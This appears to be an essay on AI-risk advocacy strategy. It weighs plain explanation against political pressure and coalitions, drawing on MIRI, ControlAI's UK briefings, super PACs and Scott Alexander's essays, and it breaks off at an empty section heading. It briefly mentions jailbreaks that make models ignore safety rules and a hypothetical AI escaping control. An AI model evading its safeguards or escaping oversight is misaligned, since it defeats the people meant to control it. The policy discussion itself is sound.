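# Whether explanation is enough to change minds about AI risk, and when advocates need pressure or coalitions

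## What the disagreement is about

People who think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity mostly agree that governments should do something about it, but they disagree about how to get governments, companies and voters to act. Some say advocates should rely on explaining the danger plainly, because most people respond sensibly once they understand it. Others say the people who matter most have already heard the argument and won't change their position because of their interests, party loyalties or settled opinions, so advocates also need elections, lobbying, protest and alliances with groups that have other worries. The question has become more practical as politicians have taken up the subject. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September 2026 on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban the most powerful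 kind of AI.

Suppose an advocate in Washington has one free month. She can spend it briefing a couple of dozen lawmakers who have never heard the case, which makes sense if ignorance is holding policy back. She can spend it campaigning against one lawmaker who has heard the case, rejects it, and sits on the relevant committee, which makes sense if argument won't move him and he can stop everyone else. Or she can spend it on a child-safety group's bill about chatbots and teenagers, which has a decent chance of passing but does nothing directly about extinction. That makes sense if her own side is short of votes and other people can supply them. These are guesses about legislators rather than about AI, so two people with identical views on the technology can disagree about them.

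### What advocates claim and what they ask for

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction here means the death of all or nearly all humans. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no reasons, but the usual argument starts from the fact that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. They may be only a few years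 away, and progress could speed up further once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Nobody has shown a reliable way to control such a system, and the companies have never claimed to have one, as the director of the French think tank CeSIA points out in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The bleakest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) quoted its own book, which calls the default outcome "lethal" but the situation "not hopeless", since nobody has built superintelligence yet.

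Advocates differ widely in what they want done about AI risk. Testing is among the more modest requests. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* points readers to government tests of major models before release, which Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to. Legal safety standards go a step further, and the New York assemblyman Alex Bores put some into his RAISE Act. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping the safe applications people already have. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators would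 face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The size of the request matters when choosing a method. A lawmaker might agree to more testing after one pleasant meeting, but a rule that costs large companies a lot of money will meet organised opposition however well anyone explains it.

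### The main parties

MIRI moved much of its effort from research to public communication in 2023. One of its teams now works to alert the world to the danger, and another works on an international halt. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in person, and its head, Miotti, urged governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). PauseAI's volunteers hold street protests and call for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. The AI companies build those systems and lobby over the rules for them, although several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement and called for a slowdown in 2026.

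Two networks of super PACs oppose each other over AI regulation. Super PACs are US campaign organisations that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want few restrictions on AI, started with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Eth describes in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* how people worried about AI's direction set up Public First to counter it. The White House can also help or obstruct any federal rule. In late 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, was attacking safety advocates in particular. Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that this was partly because they had no allies among Republican senators and attacking them was politically safe.

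### Four ways of moving people

Explanation means giving listeners one's actual reasons and evidence in a form they can check. Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's briefing programme, does this when he meets lawmakers. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that the evidence he shares most often is the 2023 statement. A lawmaker can check in a minute who signed it. The signatures are good evidence that serious people are worried but weaker evidence that they are right, so an honest briefing must also give the reasons for concern.

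Persuasion is broader than explanation and covers any attempt to change a belief or attitude through communication, including framing and emotional appeal. The industry's side has used persuasion with very little explanation in it. *The Influence Machine* retells WIRED's reporting on undisclosed payments to lifestyle influencers by Build American AI, a non-profit that Leading the Future funds. Viewers saw a creator sharing a personal opinion and had no way to find out who had paid for it. Safety advocates use framing too. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) reluctantly suggests that advocates present today's approach to AI to ambitious technologists as a "low-status sucker's game". Someone who believes that can say it honestly, but it appeals to status.

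Some authors use "persuasion" more narrowly. Alfour divides advocacy into attention, information, persuasion and action, and defines persuasion as "Getting people to care about it". He calls this "literally the easiest step", because people already care about staying alive. One commenter objected that persuading someone normally means convincing them that something is true. Alfour is claiming only that a lawmaker who learns of the risk won't need convincing to care about it, not that minds are easy to change, as the ordinary meaning would suggest. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* uses the word differently again, to mean adding or replacing beliefs, and uses "framing" for changing how much weight a person gives to existing beliefs.

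Political pressure means changing what a decision-maker gains or loses by a choice, whatever that person believes, through votes, money, lobbying, protest or law. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. According to the magazine The Argument, Fairshake ran advertisements against politicians who opposed cryptocurrency, or for their opponents. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, and Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) connects the choice to his RAISE Act. The spending was presumably aimed partly at other legislators considering similar bills. It was not an attempt to change Bores's mind about safety standards.

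Coalition-building means joining with groups that want the same policy for different reasons. In February 2026, 33 British MPs signed a motion asking the government to restrict chatbots according to their risk of causing mental harm, especially to children. An advocate who wants binding rules on AI because of extinction risk could work with those MPs now without either side converting the other, but they would have to agree on what to say in public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement that draws on people's existing sense of unfairness, and accepts that safety advocates may have to give up some control of their message to build it.

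A single act can belong to several of these categories. When Sanders presented his ban six weeks before the midterm elections, he described a danger and also told politicians that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A candidate who has to answer a question about superintelligence at a public meeting learns something about the subject and also that voters may hold the answer against her.

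### Mistake theory and conflict theory

How the advocate should spend her month depends partly on what sort of activity politics is. *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes two views, building on a distinction by one of his commenters. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. The state is ill, everyone is a doctor, and the doctors disagree because the case is hard or some of them are wrong. Debate is therefore the main business, and hiring someone to shout a diagnosis outside the hospital only gets in the way. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between blocs with opposed interests. An employee can debate a raise with her boss, but both know they are on opposite sides and that the result will depend mostly on how much power each has. On this view, cleverness is overrated, and the powerless win by uniting and turning up.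 Alexander leaned towards mistake theory as generally more helpful, but allowed that both could be partly true.

Mistake theory has some support in AI policy. In an essay, CeSIA's director estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The essay presents this as a rough guess from someone whose organisation holds such conversations. But if it is even half right, ignorance explains a good deal of inaction, and briefings are an easy remedy. A conflict theorist would point to a different figure in the same essay, that of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. That imbalance is consistent with either theory. Companies may do well because officials hear mainly their side, which more explaining would fix, or because they have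 the money and standing to get the meetings, which it would not.

The 2023 statement is hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of mistake theory. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, so they already knew that AI might cause extinction, yet their companies went on building more capable systems. In their defence, the signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority, not for a halt, and each man may think the world is safer with his own company in the lead. Still, their shared belief in the danger did not lead them to agree to stop, and competition between their companies is an obvious possible reason.

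Explanation still has a use under conflict theory. Alexander imagines a paid expert with a PowerPoint presentation who tells the public that taxing the rich would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt. One reply in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) was that the people who believe the presentation are simply mistaken, and that reason could win them over. It may not work on the expert, who is paid to say it. Much AI advocacy similarly explains the risk to one audience in order to put pressure on another. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* wrote off most AI researchers and the officials then running US policy as people who had made up their minds, and recommended informing the general public so that politicians would have an incentive to act. A commenter disagreed about the researchers, saying that they revise their opinions on these questions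 all the time. AI policy very likely involves both mistaken beliefs and conflicting interests, and an advocate needs to know which she is dealing with in the person whose decision she wants to change.

### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says advocates should "just explain the risk" may mean any of three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest of the three claims is that explanation is the best tool to use first. Alfour says explicitly that organisations should inform all the politicians, and only then think about politics and "practical compromises". *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* gives a different reason for much the same order. It argues that attempts to change beliefs work best on people who know little, and best of all the first time, so the public's first contact with the subject should not be a small protest that looks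 like the work of a fringe. Someone who accepts this claim can still spend the second month on a campaign. It is the easiest of the three to believe because it requires only that many decision-makers are uninformed. It doesn't help with the hostile lawmaker in the example, who has already been briefed.

A stronger claim is that explanation is the best main tool and deserves most of the time and money over several years. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* comes close to this claim. It argues that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and that people come round through repeated conversations. But it compares advocacy with research, not explanation with pressure. CeSIA's director says that convincing policymakers and penalizing them for inaction both matter, and declines to rank them, though he adds that the work of convincing has barely started.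 Proving the stronger claim would require evidence that briefings lead to decisions that require sacrifice as well as easy ones. A commenter on Alfour's essay gave a good reason for doubt: information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but lawmakers have to accept a whole worldview before they pass a law that prevents people from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he is aiming for a sequence of increasingly difficult public actions. That is a reasonable plan, but it relies on his prediction that the earlier actions will lead to the later ones.

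The third claim, that explanation is the only legitimate tool, is a moral one, so counting signatures cannot settle it. It draws on Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), in which Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of people who are right, whereas rhetoric and violence work equally well for either side. Alexander was defending debate against people who had given up on it, not arguing that lobbying is wrong. Alfour appeals to a duty of honesty, saying that people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy should make that belief abundantly clear. That duty excludes some tactics. One critic accused ControlAI of having campaigned against deepfakes mainly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and did not defend hiding one's reasons.

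But an advocate can apply pressure honestly. She can tell voters the truth about a lawmaker's record, and she can support the child-safety bill while saying openly that her own reason for wanting AI regulated is the risk of extinction. The strict version is also hard to reconcile with what many advocates are asking for. A ban enforced with prison terms is political pressure on companies, and few of its supporters would wait until every chief executive agreed. A defender could answer that coercing companies by law is fine as long as argument alone persuaded the legislators who voted for it. That position is coherent but difficult to follow in practice, because legislators answer to voters and an election is itself a form of pressure.

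## The case for relying on explanation

### Debate as an asymmetric weapon

Alexander wrote the Slate Star Codex essay on asymmetric weapons in response to Brexit and Donald Trump's first election, and it doesn't discuss AI. The journalist Tim Harford had argued that people mostly resist facts and that good storytelling might reach them instead. Nathan Robinson, writing from the left, had recommended rhetoric and emotional appeal against Trump. Alexander objected that the other side can use these methods equally well. If a public health institute films a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can film one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If both films are good, viewers learn nothing about which side is right, and the side that is right wins about half the time, by luck. Force and campaign money work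 the same way. Leading the Future's money buys the same number of advertisements whether or not its backers are right about AI.

Argument is different because the side that is right can usually find better evidence and survive more questions. Alexander claims this only for debates that meet five conditions. The two people who disagree must talk to each other, so a columnist demanding that opponents read his article doesn't count. Both must want to take part. They must respect each other, and each must accept that they may be wrong. There should be no audience keeping score. They must also agree on the question and stick to it.

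Very little AI advocacy meets these conditions. Advertisements aren't conversations, and televised debates have an audience. The private briefings ControlAI gives lawmakers come closer, though the briefer is there to convince the lawmaker and presumably doesn't expect to be converted. Even Alexander doesn't always want these conditions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI is so dangerous, that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth. He had challenged Pinker to one anyway, because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. By Alexander's account, the two had been arguing since 2022 about whether AI would keep getting more intelligent, and Pinker had not changed his mind.

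Alexander had several replies to the claim that facts never persuade anyone. Harford had used facts to argue for it, so he must have expected them to work on his readers. Some of those facts were also shaky. Harford cited Nyhan and Reifler's research on the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly, but Porter and Wood got the opposite result when they tried to replicate the original finding. The four researchers then ran a study together and found that fact-checking generally doesn't backfire. Alexander also argued that anyone who thinks half the population is immune to facts should worry about being in that half.

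He also had some evidence from his own blog. After he made a case against voting for Trump, several Trump supporters wrote that it had shifted some of their views or given them something to think about. He saw no sudden conversions and didn't expect any. He compared the process to psychotherapy, in which a patient who is sure that everyone hates her may begin to doubt it after months of conversation. The comments came from people who chose to read a long political essay and answer it politely, so they are evidence that argument can move some opponents a little, but not that it moves most of them.

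### How small advantages add up

Alexander describes truth as a weak signal that gets stronger as more people learn to detect it. A small calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a government checks a disputed claim about AI several times, for example by asking an outside expert or hearing both sides in committee. Each check favours the true side with probability p, independently of the others, and the government goes with whichever side wins most of the n checks, where n is odd. The probability that the true side wins is

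P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k is the number of checks the true side wins and the sum runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. With five checks and p = 0.6, the true side has to win three, four or five of them. The probabilities are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%.

| Chance that one check favours the true side | True side wins most of 5 checks | True side wins most of 101 checks |
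|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 68% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 52% | 58% |
| 0.49 | 48% | 42% |
| 0.40 | 32% | 2% |

The probabilities per check are invented, but they illustrate a general result, Condorcet's jury theorem. At 0.6, a modest advantage in each check becomes near-certainty after a hundred checks, which is what Alexander is hoping for. At 0.51, where the debate is so noisy that the truth barely helps, it takes roughly 560 checks to match five at 0.6, and more than 10,000 to reach 98%. So an advocate who is short of time should probably have a few long conversations with people who will look things up, rather than many arguments on social media.

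Independence also matters, because if 101 officials all take their opinion from the same expert, the government is relying on one judgment and its chance of being right stays at 60%. The 2023 statement on extinction risk may have this weakness to some extent, since some signatories may have trusted the others instead of working through the argument themselves.

The calculation also shows why deadlines are a problem. Suppose a serious check takes about seven months and superintelligence is three years away. The government then has time for five checks, and the wrong side wins about one time in three even if the debate is good. In most political disputes the losers can try again after the next election, but if advocates are right about extinction, there may be no second try. Alexander, who was thinking of ordinary politics, admitted in 2017 that his method was "too slow and uncertain for a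 world that needs more wisdom now".

MIRI's history suggests how slow explanation can be. MIRI's leaders endorsed a statement, listed among its updates in autumn 2026, that the organisation had been warning about extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger. MIRI turned to policymakers late, so this isn't quite twenty years of failed explanation. But the argument was available to anyone who looked for it, and for most of that time few people in government did.

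Alexander's partial answer is that advocates don't need to convince everybody. He pointed out that changing 2% of minds would have flipped three of the previous four US presidential elections, and he hoped that the people most open to argument, such as scientists and writers, would have disproportionate influence. In AI policy, advocates might need to convince only a dozen members of a committee. That is much faster if those members are persuadable, but if they aren't, good arguments that persuade other people are less useful.

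### When debate favours the wrong side

Alexander himself later raised a more basic worry. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an episode based on one of his essays, he asked whether the asymmetry might be reversed on some issues, so that careful debate leads people away from the truth. He had been reading *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich's book on how cultures accumulate useful practices that none of their members can explain. One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide that some Amazonian peoples spend days processing. A clever newcomer might notice that boiling removes the bitter taste, persuade everyone to skip the other steps, and slowly poison them. LessWrong's *asymmetric weapons*, an entry on a forum where much of the AI risk debate happens, records a similar warning from Davis Kingsley that some methods work better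 for the bad side.

These are the rows below 0.5 in the table, where more debate makes things worse. It's hard to know which row AI risk belongs in. Advocates could complain that the case for racing takes one sentence (if we don't build it, China will), while it takes much longer to explain why an AI system might end up with goals its makers never intended. In a short meeting, that would put them at a disadvantage even if they were right. A sceptic could answer that the extinction argument is the sort of long, clever reasoning that wins debates and then turns out to be false. One commenter on MIRI's strategy made the related complaint that MIRI relies heavily on analogies and rarely predicts anything people could check before the catastrophe, so the debate lacks the kind of evidence that would normally correct it.

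An advocate who relies on debate should also accept that they might lose for good reasons. If the extinction argument is wrong, better debate should reduce support for a ban on superintelligence.

Alexander's argument therefore supports explanation as the main tool when the debate is good and there are years to conduct it. When the deadline is short, it supports only the weaker claim that advocates should explain first. It doesn't show that explanation is the only legitimate tool, because Alexander tells his readers to use symmetric weapons as well, if only because the other side will. He criticizes people who mistake those weapons for a long-term solution.

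### Laws written by people who understand the danger

Some advocates propose AI rules without mentioning extinction, hoping to slow the technology down a bit or build relationships with politicians that will be useful later. In his post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Mikhail Samin argues that this can make extinction harder to prevent, even if they win the rules they propose.

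Advocates might persuade a government to act against AI that helps people make biological weapons, and against "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Companies could respond by solving those two problems. In Samin's example, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6, which didn't exist when he wrote, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. The companies then comply with the law and go on building more capable systems until one escapes control, which the law was never meant to prevent.

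Samin thinks advocates would struggle to come back later and ask for a stronger law. Lawmakers would have to reopen a subject they had finished with, accept that there was a second and much larger danger, and forgive the advocates for having worried about it all along without saying so. Everyone else who had agreed to the first law would also need convincing, including people who had expected to enjoy the economic benefits of AI once the jailbreaks were fixed. Samin says it is easier to explain the real problem at the start, because politicians are adults who can follow the argument and a threat to everyone's life obviously deserves their time.

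His two smaller warnings are that intelligence officials who hear that AI could hack anything may want it first, and that advocates who argue from other people's worries may get the details wrong. Samin describes a group whose website predicted that bad actors would use AI to shut down the internet and make society collapse. He thought a cybersecurity expert would have dismissed the story, partly because defenders can also use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. The group made some changes after he spoke to it.

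Some commenters disagreed with him. One said that advocates can raise extinction and propose modest rules at the same time, and that experience with modest rules makes it easier to get stronger ones. Another supposed an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way, and a 20% chance that it happens very fast. If an incremental strategy works half the time in the gradual world and never in the fast one, it succeeds 40% of the time overall, compared with 5% for a strategy that works 5% of the time in either world. With those success rates, the incremental strategy is better as long as the gradual world is more than 10% likely.

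The assumption that incremental rules work half the time is questionable. Samin writes in his post that a couple of extra years won't be enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to have. If he is right, incremental rules might have almost no chance even in the gradual world, and the two sides disagree about AI rather than politics. Samin later added two notes to the post, writing that he had changed his mind and that the post still communicated something useful but no longer fully represented his views.

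I think the argument is most convincing about order. Someone has to explain the danger before anyone drafts the law, or the draft will address something else. This supports the weakest version of the claim, that explanation comes first. It also gives some support to the stronger version for laws meant to stop superintelligence, since officials will have to interpret and update those laws for years. But not every legislator who votes for such a law has to understand it. A yes vote from a legislator responding to angry voters counts as much as one from a legislator who has read the arguments, as long as the people who write and enforce the law know what it is for.

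### Whether frankness earns trust

MIRI made a different case for explanation in its 2024 communications strategy. It worried that politicians, who are used to compromise, would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it did nothing. MIRI thinks they will impose a worldwide halt only if they truly understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI gave three reasons for saying this bluntly. Many other organisations were already making softer arguments, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, but candid arguments were lacking. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them and have grown numb to it. And a request as drastic as a worldwide shutdown needs the full reason behind it, because a moderate message won't motivate anyone to act on it. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to things.

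The gap is a reason for one organisation to be blunt while others bargain, but it would disappear if everyone followed MIRI's example. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues more broadly that more people should say what they actually believe, perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. Soares thinks listeners treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the danger as a serious problem if the speaker does.

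Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest worry they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official responded with much bigger worries, including one the guests had been too cautious to mention, which was that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

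Soares's other evidence is the praise he collected for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That's better than I would have guessed, but Soares also reports less flattering responses. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. As of June 2025, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. Frankness seems to have made the conversation easier, but not safe enough for politicians to join publicly.

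SB 1047 is the hardest case to interpret. As Soares describes it, the California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it in a weakened form and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology companies, which suggested to him that they had never understood it was about extinction. He thought a bill requiring annual reports gave them little reason to. Soares acknowledged that the episode was consistent with both theories, so it doesn't show which is right.

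Critics who shared many of Soares's concerns replied that advocates have to start from what the listener already believes. If an advocate treats the danger as obvious when the listener finds it strange, the listener may feel stupid or decide that the advocate is an ideologue, and will find it harder to ask why anyone should believe it. One critic suggested stating the worry plainly while admitting which parts are harder to accept. It is easier to believe that AI will be a huge deal than that it might want to take our stuff. Soares mostly agreed. He wasn't asking anyone to pretend, and by "cowardice" he meant leaving out the real worry, not expressing it gently.

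They agreed less about the bill. The same critic asked who would have switched sides to support a stronger SB 1047, since the AI companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. Soares recalled thinking that his version was less likely to pass but would have been better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. The critic also thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had already been receptive in 2023, and he partly credited people who had been blunt with them. Both explanations are plausible, and anecdotes from private meetings won't show how much each contributed.

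Another critic pointed out that honest people won't all have the same message. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think a badly designed halt would make things worse, and so can't honestly tell a senator that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what kind of stop. Soares thought such people could at least say the companies were being reckless.

Frankness can earn trust without winning agreement. The same sceptical commenter who complained about MIRI's analogies began by thanking it for being so straightforward. The commenter then put the chance of extinction below 20%, against the more than 80% attributed to several people at MIRI, and called the case for shutting down the field premature.

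This argument supports explaining first and a rule against hiding one's reasons. The evidence for explanation as the main tool is weaker, because praising a book is much easier than voting against a powerful industry. Soares's friend came to think the endorsements were "slightly breaking" earlier assumptions about the Overton window, the range of policies politicians think they can support without looking extreme. But the friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, since what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

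### How MIRI's methods changed in 2025 and 2026

MIRI never relied on explanation alone. In its 2024 strategy, it assumed that elected politicians want to please voters, and it asked supporters to vote with AI risk in mind. But it said it wasn't investing in protests or grassroots campaigns, which didn't suit its strengths, although some of its staff went to protests in a personal capacity.

The book was MIRI's main project of 2025. In December, MIRI reported that various members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but that it was not yet clear how much action would follow. MIRI also planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked, which would be much better than collecting anecdotes. Money soon became less of an obstacle. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz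 and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

By mid-2026 MIRI was promoting activities it had left to others two years earlier. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) gave readers the time, place and registration link for a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, and urged them to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. It also introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for those other subjects will become more willing to hear about the long-term danger. This doesn't seem to be what Samin was warning about, because MIRI is open about its main worry.

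In November it went further and launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinema and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the video says superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why, and that neither the video nor the website defines the word. On this account, the advertisement only persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believe. Another user thought the advertisement was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the basic idea. Either way, an advertisement with no argument is a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, because an AI company could make an equally moving one about curing cancer.

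Soares has also joined people who reject his main argument. He and Pinker both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to gain money and power. MIRI's goal and central claim are the same as in 2024, but it now combines explanation with public mobilisation and paid persuasion. That is reasonable if explanation comes first, but it would be odd if MIRI thought explanation was enough.

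### Whether anything else is legitimate

None of these arguments shows that explanation is the only legitimate tool. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes closest to a moral case for that view. Buterin takes from Alexander's old essays the rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Someone who is sure of being right may feel entitled to use underhanded tactics, but the opponent is often just as sure, with equally good reasons. If both sides reason this way, they can ruin the thing they are fighting over.

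Buterin used the rule against Alexander himself. Alexander opposes "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and tell people why. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more safety-minded companies stay ahead of their rivals and use the lead to make their AI safe before releasing it. Buterin replied that this is the opposite of what Alexander used to stand for, because it amounts to the good guys racing the bad guys. Alexander answered, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Even *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a harsh critique, accepts that he still supports advocacy for a pause, and the disagreement is about what to do if that advocacy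 fails.

Buterin's rule excludes secretly paying influencers but still allows campaigns to tell voters the truth about a lawmaker's record, since elections would probably work better than they do now if every campaign did that.

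## Explaining the risk to lawmakers face to face

ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament comes closest to testing whether explanation alone can change minds, because in its first year the campaign was almost entirely explanation. Its staff wrote to politicians they had never met, told them in meetings that superintelligence might kill everyone, and asked them to sign a public statement.

### How the Direct Institutional Plan works

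ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI wants governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research, require companies to show before running a system that it won't use those capabilities, and license advanced AI development. The second step is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI publishes the plan so that people in other countries can follow it without waiting for ControlAI.

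With lawmakers, the second step proceeds in stages. A staff member contacts a politician without an introduction. If the politician agrees to meet, the staff member explains superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what a government could do about it, then asks for a signature. Staff later ask signatories to speak publicly and eventually to act in Parliament, for example by speaking in a debate or backing an amendment. The meetings have no fixed script. China comes up in some of them, and one briefer responds that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable.

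Alfour built the plan on the view that most lawmakers have never heard the argument. Many don't know the word "superintelligence", or that AI systems might soon do the work of building better AI systems. He thinks it is easy to get them to care once they know, and that the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them and getting them to act. A lawmaker who will sit through a briefing may never find time for a book. The most useful evidence, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, was almost three years old when Alfour wrote, and he thought its signatories had become less explicit since. One backbencher can't do much alone, so ControlAI has to work out something specific for each person to do.

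According to Alfour, policy experts warned him before the campaign that extinction was too far outside the Overton window to raise with politicians, and some advised him to talk about current issues instead. ControlAI had begun with several short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, and then raised money for a longer one on superintelligence and extinction. It tried traditional methods first, but the results were unclear. In December 2024, it started writing to British lawmakers about extinction.

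### What the campaign achieved in Britain

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they urge the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Signatories therefore endorse the claim about security but only acknowledge what others have said about extinction. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and the government had already promised the regulation they ask for.

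ControlAI recruited its first 20 or so supporters in under three months, more than one in three of the lawmakers it had briefed. Most of the later figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Ninety-three were from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. Among politicians who weren't already supporters before the meeting, about 48.5% signed.

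Probably 40 or more of the 125 signatories came by a route other than a meeting, such as replying to an email. Even if all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only 78 signatures, so dividing 125 by 160 overstates how often a meeting led to a signature. Constituents wrote some of those emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these produced between five and ten signatures. An email from a voter is a mild form of political pressure, so the campaign did not rely on explanation alone, but the pressure seems to have contributed little.

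About three people did the parliamentary work in Britain. Three people working for sixteen months is four staff-years, so the yield was

125 ÷ (3 × 16/12) ≈ 31 signatures per staff-year.

That leaves out everyone else at ControlAI, which had between 9 and 15 employees. Counting all of them lowers the figure to between 6 and 10, but that is too low, since many of them were working on other things. About 46 of the signatories were members of the House of Commons, so the three staff recruited between 11 and 12 MPs per staff-year.

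One commenter on Alfour's essay asked whether ten times the staff could get 350 of the 650 MPs to sign. At the existing rate, the remaining 304 would take about 26 staff-years, which a team of 30 could finish in under a year. But that rate probably wouldn't last, because the MPs who accept a meeting with a stranger about superintelligence are presumably more curious than their colleagues. Even if every MP accepted a meeting and 48.5% signed, that would make 315, slightly less than a majority. To get more signatures, ControlAI would have to win over MPs who had heard the briefing and said no, and it hasn't published evidence on how often that happens.

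### Canada and the United States

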